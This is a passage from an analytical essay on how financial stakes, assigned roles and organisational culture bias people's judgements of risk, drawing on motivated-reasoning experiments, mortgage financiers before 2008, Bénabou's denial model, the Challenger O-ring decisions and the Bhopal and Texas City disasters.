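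The effect of motives on memory is less clear. Moore and colleagues suggest that arguments people make in one role come to mind more easily when they later try to be neutral, but their experiments did not test this separately. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a study in which managers misremembered feedback on their past performance in ways that kept them overconfident. The managers' motives were not randomly assigned, so the study is weaker evidence than an experiment would be that motives caused the errors.

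### When people don't believe what would pay

A financial interest is not always enough to distort a belief. People often don't overestimate their chances of winning money, as Engelmann and colleagues found when they offered gains instead of threatening losses. In *Belief Updating*, Barron (2021) found no sign that people gave good news more weight than bad news about whether they would receive money. In *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, Coutts (2019) found that people responded unevenly to new information, but they did so just as much when they had no stake in the answer. Wishful thinking can't explain that pattern, though a researcher who had tested only questions with money at stake might have mistaken it for motivated reasoning.

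People in these experiments could only hope for an outcome. The beliefs of the agents, debaters and advisers may have moved more because they had to make a case to someone else. An engineer who must defend a design to a regulator is closer to the debaters than to someone hoping for a winning ticket. But this comparison is across very different tasks, and Qiao's urn experiment found a small effect of pay on people who had nobody to persuade.

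Larger payments may even make people less likely to believe what they are paid to say. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to tell someone that a boring task was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, students who received $1 later rated the task 1.8 points higher than students who had not been asked to praise it. Those who received $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to say something untrue, while students paid $1 needed another reason and so came to see the task as more enjoyable. Moore and colleagues suggest this may be why pay made so little difference to their agents.

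The experiment was small, and participants received no reward for accurate ratings. But if the explanation is right, an executive who knows they are reassuring investors to support the share price could see the danger more clearly than a modestly paid engineer who has spent years explaining why the work is worthwhile.

### From student volunteers to engineers and executives

The debaters' biases were on average about a fifth as large as those in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues put several of the effects on a common scale:

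| Setting | Number of people | Judgement that shifted | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a gamble after advising on it | 99 | Own choice of the risky gamble | 1.15 |
| Mock lawsuit | 160 | Predicted award | 0.83 |
| Wage bargaining | 40 | Fair wage | 0.78 |
| Having to persuade others, in speech, of one's test score | 688 | Belief about own score | 0.31 |
| Debating tournaments | 473 | Belief in convenient facts | 0.26 |
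| Having to persuade others, in writing, of one's test score | 600 | Belief about own score | 0.11 |

The three largest effects come from the three smallest samples. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may have favoured striking results, and that laboratory researchers may have picked topics on which people easily persuade themselves. The lower half of the table is probably a better guide to how a single assignment affects a professional.

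Training doesn't seem to remove the bias. The more experienced and successful debaters were less biased about facts, but just as biased about which side had the stronger case. Stark and Milyavsky, who assigned 468 American law students to opposite sides of a simulated injury claim, report that earlier research found overconfidence and self-serving ideas of fairness among practising lawyers too. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a field study of Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards that found the same bias about fairness in real negotiations.

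People may keep the bias even when it harms them. In the wage-bargaining experiment in Thompson and Loewenstein's *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (1992), if a pair failed to agree, a strike followed that was costly for both sides. Pairs with more biased ideas of a fair wage had longer strikes. The researchers did not assign the size of the bias at random, so something else about those pairs, such as stubbornness, may have contributed.

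Engineers and executives also differ from these volunteers in ways that could make the bias larger or smaller. They hold their roles for years instead of minutes, and they have salaries, shares and reputations at stake. But they can run tests, and some of them find out fairly soon when they are wrong. They also chose their jobs, so in a real company the role's effect adds to any effect of selection.

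A shift of a few points is also hard to apply to a rare disaster, because the debaters' beliefs were mostly near 50% and a 1% risk cannot fall by 3.5 points. One way to do it is to assume that a stake changes the odds by the same proportion at every probability. Moving from 50% to 46.5% reduces the odds by about 13%, and the same reduction would turn a 1% risk into about 0.87%. If ten people in turn each lowered the previous person's odds by that proportion, the last would report about 0.25%. None of these experiments tested such a chain, and even a fourfold error would be much too small to explain a disagreement in which one group puts a risk a hundred times higher than another.

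## What mortgage financiers believed before the 2008 crash

Bonuses and assigned roles modestly shifted the judgements of loan officers, auditors and debaters. The failures in American mortgage finance were far larger. House prices in twenty large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% by 2011. The worst financial crisis since the Great Depression began after prices started to fall.

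In securitization, a bank buys thousands of home loans from lenders and pools them. It then sells investors the right to the borrowers' payments, usually in slices that take losses in a set order. The lenders and the bank earn money when they sell, while the investors lose money if borrowers stop paying.

Mortgage financiers could profit from loans they knew to be bad. They may have recognized the risk and passed it on to buyers, or they may have believed the loans were sound. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for the US Congress, reported in 2011 that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions." In a minority report, other commissioners objected that warning signs are easiest to see in hindsight.

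### Home purchases as evidence of belief

Financiers' statements are weak evidence of what they believed. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, who worked in the insurer AIG's financial products business, told investors that he could hardly imagine a realistic scenario in which AIG lost a dollar on its mortgage deals. He may have believed this, but he had good reason to say it even if he didn't. After the crash, anyone who might be sued had a reason to claim they had suspected nothing.

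*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined the homes that people working in securitization bought and sold for themselves. A home is a large part of most families' wealth, and people don't earn bonuses at work for choosing a bad one. The purchase also leaves a dated public record that the owner can't revise. Shares in an employer are less informative about beliefs, because people may hold them out of loyalty.

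Cheng and colleagues drew their sample from the registration list for the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. They selected 613 of about 1,760 names, taking extra people from firms at the centre of the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. Removing those who worked on other kinds of loan, lived abroad or could not be identified in public records left 400 middle managers. Many of them priced mortgage securities for a living. People in such jobs, rather than chief executives, also wrote most of the e-mails, later uncovered in lawsuits, that called the securities garbage.

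One comparison group was 400 stock analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders. They worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, but had no special knowledge of housing. The other group was 400 lawyers outside real estate law, matched to the managers by age and location. The search included homes held by a spouse or a family trust, so a manager could not have hidden a house by putting it in another name (Cheng, Raina and Xiong 2013, online appendix).

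Whether managers avoided buying more homes between 2004 and 2006 is a fairer test of their foresight than whether they sold, because moving is expensive and crashes are hard to time. The study concentrated on second homes and moves to more expensive homes, since people often buy a first home because of their age or family, whatever they expect prices to do.

| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Securitization managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
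|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

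The managers neither sold early nor held back from buying. After adjusting for age and multiple-home ownership, they made 6.8 more of these purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts did in 2005, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Most of the gaps in other years could be due to chance. The managers also made 6.5 more per 100 in 2002, before the study's bubble period, so some of the difference may be unrelated to the boom. In an earlier draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) found no evident difference between managers and analysts in how readily they bought or sold between 2004 and 2006. The evidence that managers were no more cautious than outsiders is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were more optimistic.

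Managers in the most overheated market were not more careful either. Prices in Los Angeles rose by over 170% and then fell by over 40%, a much larger swing than in New York. In 2004 and 2005, managers with homes in Southern California made about 22 more of these purchases per 100 homeowners each year than analysts there did. In the New York area, the gap was between 5 and 6. But the Southern California comparison is based on only 52 people, and the gap there between managers and lawyers could be due to chance.

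To see how these decisions turned out, Cheng and colleagues assumed that each person started in 2000 with the homes they then owned and enough cash for all their later purchases. They compared each person's return by the end of 2010 with what the person would have earned by never buying or selling a home again. Trading lowered the managers' return by 3.8 percentage points and the analysts' and lawyers' returns by 2.0 points each. The difference between managers and analysts was statistically significant, but the difference between managers and lawyers was not.

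The differences among the managers were larger. The 161 who worked for issuers of securities lost 7.2 points by trading, while the 239 who worked for investors lost 1.6. The issuers' managers were selling the product, so they should have been the most likely to know enough to get out. Managers at the firms whose shares did worst in the crisis lost 7.7 points, and those at the firms that did best lost 1.3.

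The managers could have expected a crash and still bought homes if they had protected themselves another way. They didn't do this by borrowing a larger share of the price than the analysts, since both groups' mortgages typically covered about 80%. They also didn't favour states where a lender has little claim on a defaulting borrower's other assets. They spent an average of 3.4 times their income, up from 3.2 before the boom, so they don't seem to have expected their pay to collapse. But the income figures are unreliable, and nobody could see the managers' other investments. A few may have used those to bet against housing, although this was difficult and costly.

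### Chief executives and their analysts

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found that at the end of 2006 the median bank chief executive in their sample held shares and options in their own bank worth more than eight times that year's pay. The shares alone were worth an average of $61.5 million, and the chief executives had lost an average of $31.5 million on them by the end of 2008. A few very large losses raised that average, and the median loss was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters of the chief executives reported no sales of the shares they had held in 2006. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also looked for contracts that would have protected them against a fall in the share price and found none.

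Chief executives who expected a crash could have avoided most of these losses by selling. Still, holding shares is weaker evidence than buying a second home, because a chief executive who sells heavily may alarm investors and risks an insider-trading case.

Banks whose chief executives had more money at stake did worse during the crisis. A stake one standard deviation larger went with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower. This doesn't prove that the larger stakes caused the losses, but it is some evidence against the theory that executives gambled because they had little of their own to lose. *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, by Bhagat and Bolton, describes the rival view that pay programmes encouraged excessive risks that benefited executives at the expense of long-term shareholders.

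Some evidence supports that rival view. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann found that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers cashed out large amounts of performance pay between 2000 and 2008, although both firms failed in 2008. Executives who have already taken out a fortune can better afford to lose the rest, so the 2008 losses overstate how much some of them had at risk over the whole boom. But people with most of their wealth in one company have good reason to sell some of it, so regular cashing out is not a sign of foreknowledge.

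Banks also kept many of the securities they issued, and lost heavily on them. Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found in a 2012 study, summarised in Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013), that the banks' analysts understood fairly well how the securities would perform if house prices fell. But the analysts gave such a fall a very low probability, even after prices had started dropping nationwide.

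### Fraud about loans and optimism about prices

None of this clears the industry of misconduct. Tomasz Piskorski, Amit Seru and James Witkin studied how financial firms misrepresented the quality of the loans behind mortgage securities, and Cheng and colleagues cite their work among the ample evidence that securitization weakened lenders' checks on borrowers. Benjamin Keys and co-authors examined loans around a credit score of 620, a cut-off that lenders widely used. Loans to people just above it were 10% to 25% more likely to default than loans to people just below it, although a slightly better score should mean slightly fewer defaults. Lenders probably looked less carefully at applicants who scored above the cut-off. This suggests carelessness rather than fraud, and the lawsuit e-mails are more direct evidence that some people knew what they were selling.

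A person can lie about a loan and still be sincerely wrong about house prices, because rising prices hide bad loans. Suppose a borrower whose stated income is exaggerated borrows the full $200,000 price of a house and has a 40% chance of being unable to pay. If the house gains 10%, the borrower can sell it and repay the loan in full. If it loses 30%, a default costs the lender $60,000, so the expected loss is $24,000.

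A banker may know that a borrower's stated income is false and that the bank would lose $24,000 on the loan if house prices fell. The expected loss is $1,200 if the banker puts the chance of a fall at 5%, but $12,000 if the banker puts it at 50%. Optimism about prices therefore makes the fraud seem almost harmless, and a banker who has approved many such loans has a reason to stay optimistic.

In Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew*, Cheng similarly says that bankers may have known about problems with subprime securities, which were backed by loans to riskier borrowers, without foreseeing the collapse of the wider housing market. The managers in the study were not subprime borrowers, so their home purchases are weak evidence of what they thought of those loans. In their summary of the work, Cheng, Raina and Xiong argue that if Wall Street helped to relax lending standards, it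 did so without expecting a general crash.

A few of the 400 people could also have known everything without changing the average much. The person who falsified an application, the manager who pooled the loan and the analyst who forecast prices were often different people, and each could be guilty or mistaken independently of the others.

### How denial can spread through a firm

Bénabou built a model of how colleagues can end up sharing a comforting belief when none of them is lying and none is copying anyone else. A group works on a joint venture, and everyone receives the same news about whether it is sound. Each person then decides whether to carry on, at a personal cost $c$, or to stop. Person $i$ eventually receives

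$$U_i = \theta\,[\alpha e_i + (1-\alpha)\,e_{-i}]$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if that person carries on and 0 if they stop, and $e_{-i}$ is the average of their colleagues' decisions. The weight $\alpha$ is how much a person's outcome depends on their own decision, and $1-\alpha$ is how much it depends on everyone else's. The value of carrying on, $\theta$, is $\theta_H$ if the news is good and $\theta_L$ if it is bad.

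While people wait for the outcome, they feel hope and dread with strength $s$. When they get bad news, they can face it or put it out of their minds. Denial has limits because people know their own habits. Someone who always forgets bad news can't take remembering none as a good sign, and can only return to the original probability $q$ that the venture is sound.

When $\theta_L$ is negative, colleagues who carry on after bad news do damage that everyone shares. An employee who faces the truth must then accept both that the venture is failing and that colleagues are making it worse. The truth becomes more painful, so denial becomes more tempting. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". The effect is strong enough to make the group's outlook self-sustaining when

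$$(1-q)(\theta_H-\theta_L) < (1-\alpha)(-\theta_L)$$

The right-hand side is the damage that colleagues in denial do to one person, which is also how much worse the truth looks because of them. The left-hand side is the hope a habitual denier loses because they can never be sure that good news is real. If the right-hand side is larger, then for some range of $s$ the same people could settle into either shared realism or shared denial.

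As an example with invented numbers, let $\theta_H$ be 10, $\theta_L$ be −10, $q$ be 0.8, $\alpha$ be 0.2, $c$ be 1 and $s$ be 0.25. The left-hand side is 4 and the right-hand side is 8, so the condition holds. Carrying on after bad news costs a person 3: the personal cost of 1, plus 2 for their own share of the damage. Ignoring discounting and any effort needed to forget, the choice looks like this:

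| What colleagues do | Outlook if a person faces the news | Outlook if they deny it | Value of the extra hope | Cost of carrying on | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face the news and stop | 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 3 | Face it |
| Deny the news and carry on | −8 | 6 | 3.5 | 3 | Deny it |

Everyone in the denying group loses 11, while everyone in the realistic group loses nothing. Yet each person's choice makes sense given what the others are doing.

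The opposite happens when carrying on after bad news still does colleagues some good. Bénabou's example is a bank issuing ordinary mortgages, which generally remain profitable in a mild recession. Colleagues' optimism then improves everyone's prospects, which makes the truth easier to accept and keeps denial from spreading. Denial should therefore spread most easily where people's fortunes are closely tied and the venture is usually profitable but occasionally ends in disaster. It should also spread more from managers to workers than the other way, because workers can lose their jobs through a manager's delusions, while overeager workers do the manager little harm.

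Bénabou also applies the idea to markets where people can't easily sell their holdings. Investors who keep buying after bad news push the eventual price lower, which increases the loss others would have to admit on what they already own. Mortgage finance fitted this description fairly well. In the second quarter of 2007, only 36% of Lehman's balance sheet and 18% of Bear Stearns's was in assets with readily available market prices. Bear Stearns employees still held 30% of the firm's shares on its last day.

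### Motivated belief, honest error or contagion

The home purchases are good evidence that most of these managers did not foresee the crash, but Cheng and colleagues say their tests cannot show why. Bénabou cites the purchases as support for his model. They do count against the idea that the managers were only pretending to agree with their bosses, since managers who were pretending could have been cautious in private. But any sincere belief that house prices were safe would have led to the same purchases, whatever its cause.

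Analysts may well have underestimated the risk through honest error. Banks commonly fitted their models to past house prices, from a time when markets in different regions moved fairly independently. Easy credit then linked those markets, and the models did not account for this. An analyst could have used such a model in good faith and concluded that a nationwide fall was very unlikely. Honest error is a less convincing explanation for why the banks' analysts still gave a low probability to a fall that had already begun, although honest forecasters can also be slow to abandon a model.

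The 2012 draft compared the securitization managers with real estate lawyers, who knew the housing market but were not direct parties to the deals. The lawyers did significantly better with their own homes between 2004 and 2010, mainly by buying less aggressively. Cheng and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that nobody could have seen the crash coming. The result also fits motivated belief, because the group with knowledge and less of a stake was more cautious. But the lawyers did not work with the banks' models or share the managers' colleagues, and they may have been more careful to begin with. The comparison deserves limited weight for these reasons and because the 2014 article does not include it.

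The poor results of managers at issuing firms also have several explanations. These managers had the most to gain from believing in the securities, but they also worked among others who were selling them. Cheng and colleagues point out that such firms may prefer optimistic staff because they cost less to motivate, so the managers' employers may have selected them for optimism. Managers in Southern California may have caught the local enthusiasm, but analysts living there were surrounded by it too. That enthusiasm alone would not explain why the managers bought so much more, unless their work made them more receptive to it.

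In Bénabou's model, denial depends heavily on whether people are hurt by their colleagues' mistakes, so it should be more common among staff whose savings and careers depend on the firm than among staff who could leave without much loss. If people only copied their colleagues, this difference shouldn't appear. The home-purchase study did not compare managers in this way, but it did collect employment histories, which it used to identify people who had lost their jobs. Similar records could show whether the same person bought property more cautiously before joining an issuing firm or after leaving one.

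## How engineers and managers came to accept warning signs

Engineers on the American space shuttle had much plainer warnings than mortgage analysts, who had no recent nationwide fall in house prices to learn from. On 28 January 1986 hot gas leaked through a joint in one of Challenger's boosters, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. For more than four years, engineers had been finding damaged seals in boosters recovered from earlier flights.

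### How the limit moved

The boosters consisted of stacked segments, and rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints. The rings were supposed to come through a flight undamaged, but hot gas sometimes wore away part of a ring, which engineers called erosion, or leaked past it, which they called blow-by.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how people at NASA came to accept this damage. She called the process normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat repeated departures from its own safety standard as acceptable. Each cycle began when a sign of danger appeared, such as an eroded ring, and someone formally acknowledged it. Engineers reviewed the evidence and found a fix, or a reason to expect the damage to stay within bounds. Managers then formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew and came back. When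 the next damaged ring appeared, people compared it with the damage they had accepted last time, when they should have compared it with the original design. Between 1977 and 1986, the limit moved a long way in small steps, and NASA didn't notice how far its standard had changed.

One fix for the O-ring problem was a heat-resistant putty that served as an extra seal. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the shuttle kept returning, so such repairs seemed to work and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. But the putty also made O-ring erosion harder to predict, because the strength of the gas jet depended on holes that formed in the putty.

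The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, examined the arguments NASA used in these reviews. In one, officials noted that gas on an earlier flight had eroded a ring a third of the way through its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so the officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three." In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Even though the bridge hasn't collapsed, it has no safety factor, because the beam wasn't designed to crack.

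NASA also predicted erosion with a formula fitted to data on a similar material. The data points ranged from about half to about twice the values on the fitted curve. So even if the formula was right on average, a flight with a predicted erosion of a third of the radius could easily have had two-thirds.

Feynman found a similar drift in the rules for the shuttle's main engines, a separate system from the boosters. At first, two sample engines each had to run without failure for twice the certified time. NASA then applied the rule to components, because it kept replacing parts of the engines. When cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made that time the limit and abandoned the twofold margin. Finally, officials argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, not a crack, and by that definition no engine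 had ever failed. Feynman admitted that inspecting for cracks might be enough to keep the engine safe.

Each of these changes loosened the rule. Honest mistakes about an unfamiliar engine should sometimes have tightened the rule, so the pattern suggests that something biased the decisions toward loosening it. This evidence is only moderate, since Feynman picked the examples to illustrate a decline.

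### Whether managers knowingly gambled

Vaughan found that nobody had broken any rules or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk. The managers had conformed to their organisation's norms, which had changed. "Behaviour that outsiders see as objectively deviant can become normal," she told Times Higher Education. According to Psych Safety's summary of her book, she rejects the usual explanation given after the accident, that managers under schedule and budget pressure knowingly overrode their engineers, as a story of "amoral calculation".

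NASA accepted the damaged O-rings in writing, in formal reviews over several years. This is a good reason to take seriously the idea that managers did not think they were gambling with astronauts' lives. If they had thought so, they would have had reason to keep the matter out of the record.

The night before the launch is harder to explain this way. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching because the weather was forecast to be much colder than at any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers discussed it privately and reversed it over their engineers' objections. The engineers didn't have enough data to prove that cold would make the seals fail. Critics of the decision argue that the burden of proof was backwards, because a launch review should require people to show that a flight is safe.

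Feynman also wrote that engineers often could not work fast enough to meet both the original safety criteria and the launch schedule. In those cases, people changed the criteria, "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments," so that flights could go ahead on time.

Vaughan accepts that there was pressure. She argues that ambitious goals and scarce resources had turned NASA's technical culture into a "culture of production", in which businesslike efficiency and deference to rank seemed reasonable. Both accounts therefore allow that the schedule influenced the standards, and they differ mainly over whether anyone was aware of that influence. Vaughan's account better explains the years of reviews, but it fits the last night less well, when engineers had just told the managers plainly that they were worried. Even then, the managers may have been sincerely unpersuaded, because Thiokol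 had repeatedly told them that eroded rings were safe to fly.

Schedule pressure didn't lower NASA's standards for the shuttle's flight software, which had to meet the same launch dates as the boosters and engines. A separate team tested the software as a hostile customer might, and treated any error found at that stage as very serious. The team had found only about six such errors. Feynman saw no sign there of the gradual self-deception he had found in the work on boosters and engines. But NASA was more relaxed about the sensors that fed the computers. It kept using certain temperature sensors for 18 months after they began to fail, until two failed at once and forced it to call off a launch.

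### What 24 safe flights could show

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one.

Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th, and all 24 earlier flights had returned safely. If each flight has a chance $p$ of disaster, and flights are independent, the chance of $n$ safe flights in a row is

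$$(1-p)^n$$

With 24 flights, this comes to 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. A record that was likely either way is weak evidence for either figure. Someone who began by giving the two figures equal odds should have changed their mind very little:

| Safe flights in a row | Chance if the risk is 1 in 100 | Chance if the risk is 1 in 100,000 | Confidence in the lower figure, starting from 50% |
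|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 79% | 99.98% | 56% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.9% | 73% |
| 300 | 5% | 99.7% | 95% |

It would have taken about 300 safe flights to make a strong case for the managers' estimate of one loss in 100,000 flights over the engineers' estimate of one in 100. A single loss is much more informative. A loss on the 25th flight, after 24 safe ones, was nearly 800 times as likely if the engineers were right as if the managers were. The shuttle flew 135 times in all, and crews died on two of those flights, or about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

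NASA had better evidence than its own short run of successes. Its range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had looked at nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed. Feynman thought a failure rate of about 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs. He thought great care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, whereas the shuttle did, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman wondered whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

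The 24 flights also produced evidence about risk besides the crews' survival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gas would erode a ring on one flight in three if the joint gave a 1 in 100 risk of losing the shuttle on each flight, but on one flight in a thousand if that risk was 1 in 100,000. A single eroded ring would then favour the higher risk by more than 300 to 1, while 24 safe landings would favour the lower one by less than 1.3 to 1. NASA counted the landings as evidence of safety and explained the erosion away.

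The engineers didn't all agree either. Feynman collected these estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

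Engineers at the company that built the engines estimated the risk to be about 33 times lower than NASA's engineers did, so low estimates did not come only from managers.

Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' figure but didn't choose between them. The managers may have used it strategically, to assure the government of success and keep the money coming. Or they may have sincerely believed it, which would mean they had hardly been talking to their own engineers.

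### Experiments on near misses

A near miss is an event that luck or a last safeguard kept from becoming an accident. Experiments suggest that people often find near misses reassuring, though they should find them alarming.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and ratings after a failure differed significantly from both. An organisation that judges managers this way will promote some of them because they were lucky.

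In a second set of experiments, participants planned the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover, using estimates of how likely its wheels were to be damaged. The supplement to Dillon and Tinsley's paper shows that everyone in one of these experiments saw the same failure data, but only one group read an extra paragraph about near misses. Participants who had information about near misses chose the riskier option more often, because the danger felt smaller to them.

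Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people were lowering the risk they felt, though not necessarily the probability they would give for a failure. They had also considered whether people were right to relax, since driving through several dust storms without damage is real evidence that storms are fairly safe if nobody knows how dangerous they are. Chen and Gesche's advisers likewise grew comfortable with a gamble, even though they knew its odds.

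Expertise did not seem to keep people from becoming less cautious after a lucky escape. According to Newswise, when asked about evacuating before a hurricane, both risk analysts and members of the public were less willing to leave if they had escaped an earlier disaster by chance.

The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. In a 2012 study, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people underestimated later danger when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but were more inclined to protect themselves when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened (recommended in Schneier 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). Both descriptions can be true of the same event. For example, an eroded O-ring showed both that the seal had held and that gas had reached it.

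These results weaken the case that NASA's managers must have been motivated to underestimate the risk, since people in the experiments relaxed even though they had no launch schedule or career to protect. But a motive could still affect which of the two descriptions someone prefers. A manager with a launch date to meet has a reason to dwell on the fact that the seal held.

### Bhopal and Texas City

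Chemical plants rely on several layers of protection, so a plant can lose one without any visible effect. In December 1984, at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid. The reaction released about 40 tonnes of gas over the city, killing thousands of people.

The plant had equipment for this kind of emergency. A refrigeration unit should have kept the tank cold and slowed the reaction, but staff had shut it down months earlier. A scrubber for neutralising escaping gas was on standby. A flare tower should have burned off the gas, but workers had disconnected it to replace a corroded pipe. Water sprays worked but could not reach the top of the stack, where the gas escaped. Union Carbide has blamed the water in the tank on sabotage by a worker. The safety systems were meant to limit the damage whatever the cause, though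 they might not have contained so large a release even in working order.

Suppose a plant has four independent defences, and each would fail in one emergency out of ten. All four would fail together in one emergency out of 10,000. With three out of use, the remaining one fails in one emergency out of ten, so a bad outcome is a thousand times as likely. On a day with no emergency, nobody at the plant would see any difference.

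The records are better for BP's refinery in Texas City. On 23 March 2005, while operators were restarting a unit that raised the octane of gasoline, they pumped liquid into a tower for three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and exploded. The blast killed 15 contract workers in or near trailers beside the unit and injured 180 people.

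In the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), investigators used the control room's computer records to examine all 19 start-ups of the unit since April 2000, including the last:

| What happened | Number of the 19 start-ups |
|---|---|
| Liquid rose above the range of the level gauge | 15 |
| It stayed above that range for more than an hour | 8 |
| Pressure rose above the alarm setting | 14 |
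| Both level and pressure stayed within limits | 1 |

The tower was 170 feet tall, but its gauge measured liquid only in the bottom 9 feet or so. Once the liquid rose above that, operators had no ready way of knowing how much was in the tower. In two start-ups since the beginning of 2003, the pressure had probably opened the relief valves and released flammable vapour through the same stack. Nobody investigated either event, and the refinery did not treat any of the 18 earlier start-ups as abnormal.

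The operators overfilled the tower because they could damage a furnace if the level dropped too low, and the level often swung sharply during a start-up. Over the 19 start-ups, the high-level alarm was active for more than 50 hours and the low-level alarm for only about five. The Board concluded that the operators knew about the danger of a low level but not about the danger of a high one. They had learned to overfill the tower from experienced colleagues, and had never seen the problem that a high level could cause.

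They couldn't have learned much about the larger danger from their experience. Seventeen of the earlier start-ups went outside the limits, and none ended in an explosion. Even if each had carried a 5% chance of an explosion, there would have been a 42% chance that none of the 17 would end in one.

Managers had access to the computer data, but engineers and supervisors said they were unaware of the deviations. Managers had also let the written procedure fall out of date, and they allowed operators to mark any step "not applicable" and carry on without a hazard analysis. In the Board's view, this signaled to operators that the procedure was only guidance. Operators who followed the outdated procedure exactly might not have been able to start the unit, so the deviations began partly as a sensible response to bad instructions.

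### How bad news weakens on its way up

People can underestimate a risk because the evidence never reaches them. In a study published in 2003, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees and found that 85% had at some time felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a complainer or troublemaker. The sample was small and the interviews were not about dangerous work in particular, but staying silent would be more harmful in a refinery than in most offices.

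Even if each level of an organization passes on most warnings, the losses can add up. If operators, supervisors and plant managers each pass on 70% of the serious warnings they know about, only 34% reach the executives. This can happen without anyone lying, if each person decides that three warnings in ten aren't worth the boss's time. Many industries collect near-miss reports partly to get around this problem.

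The shuttle estimates suggest that judgments of risk can also change more abruptly between engineers and managers. Marshall's engineers put the chance of an engine failure about 330 times higher than their managers did. If three levels of management had each lowered the figure by the same factor, that factor would have been about seven, a far bigger shift than the debaters showed. The gap is easier to explain if managers started from a different number, such as the reliability the programme had promised.

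Executives may also take reassurance from a measure that doesn't track the risk of a major accident. BP's managers tracked personal injuries, such as those from slips and falls, and saw the rate improve. Izundu quotes the finding that BP "mistakenly interpreted" this as a sign that its refineries were controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Enforcing rules about ladders and boots can prevent falls, but it does nothing to keep liquid out of a vent stack.

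BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel on the Chemical Safety Board's recommendation, with the former US secretary of state James Baker as chair. BP could comment on the facts in a draft of the panel's 2007 report, but the panel controlled the final text. Its survey of the workforce found that managers generally had a more favourable view of safety than operators and maintenance workers did. At Texas City and two other refineries, the panel found that management had not established trust and open communication with the workforce. It also warned that a long time without an accident can make people complacent, until they "forget to be afraid."

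Hospitals show a similar gap. In a study published in 2003, Sara Singer and colleagues surveyed staff at 15 California hospitals and found that frontline workers gave more answers suggesting a safety problem than senior managers did. Surveys like these can't show which group is right. Workers see more of the daily shortcuts, but managers may know about repairs and tests that workers don't. A grievance over pay or staffing could also make workers more negative about everything. At Texas City, at least, the computer records support the more negative view.

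But silence doesn't explain everything at Texas City, because some bad news was reported upwards in blunt language. The Chemical Safety Board describes a 2002 study that warned of a coming major accident at the site. A 2003 audit called the condition of the refinery's infrastructure and assets "poor", and one of the key risks identified for 2005 was "Texas City kills someone". There were also budget cuts that year. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) quotes the Board's finding that 23 people had died at the refinery in the 30 years before the explosion, and that company officials "did not intervene effectively" despite several years of warning signs.

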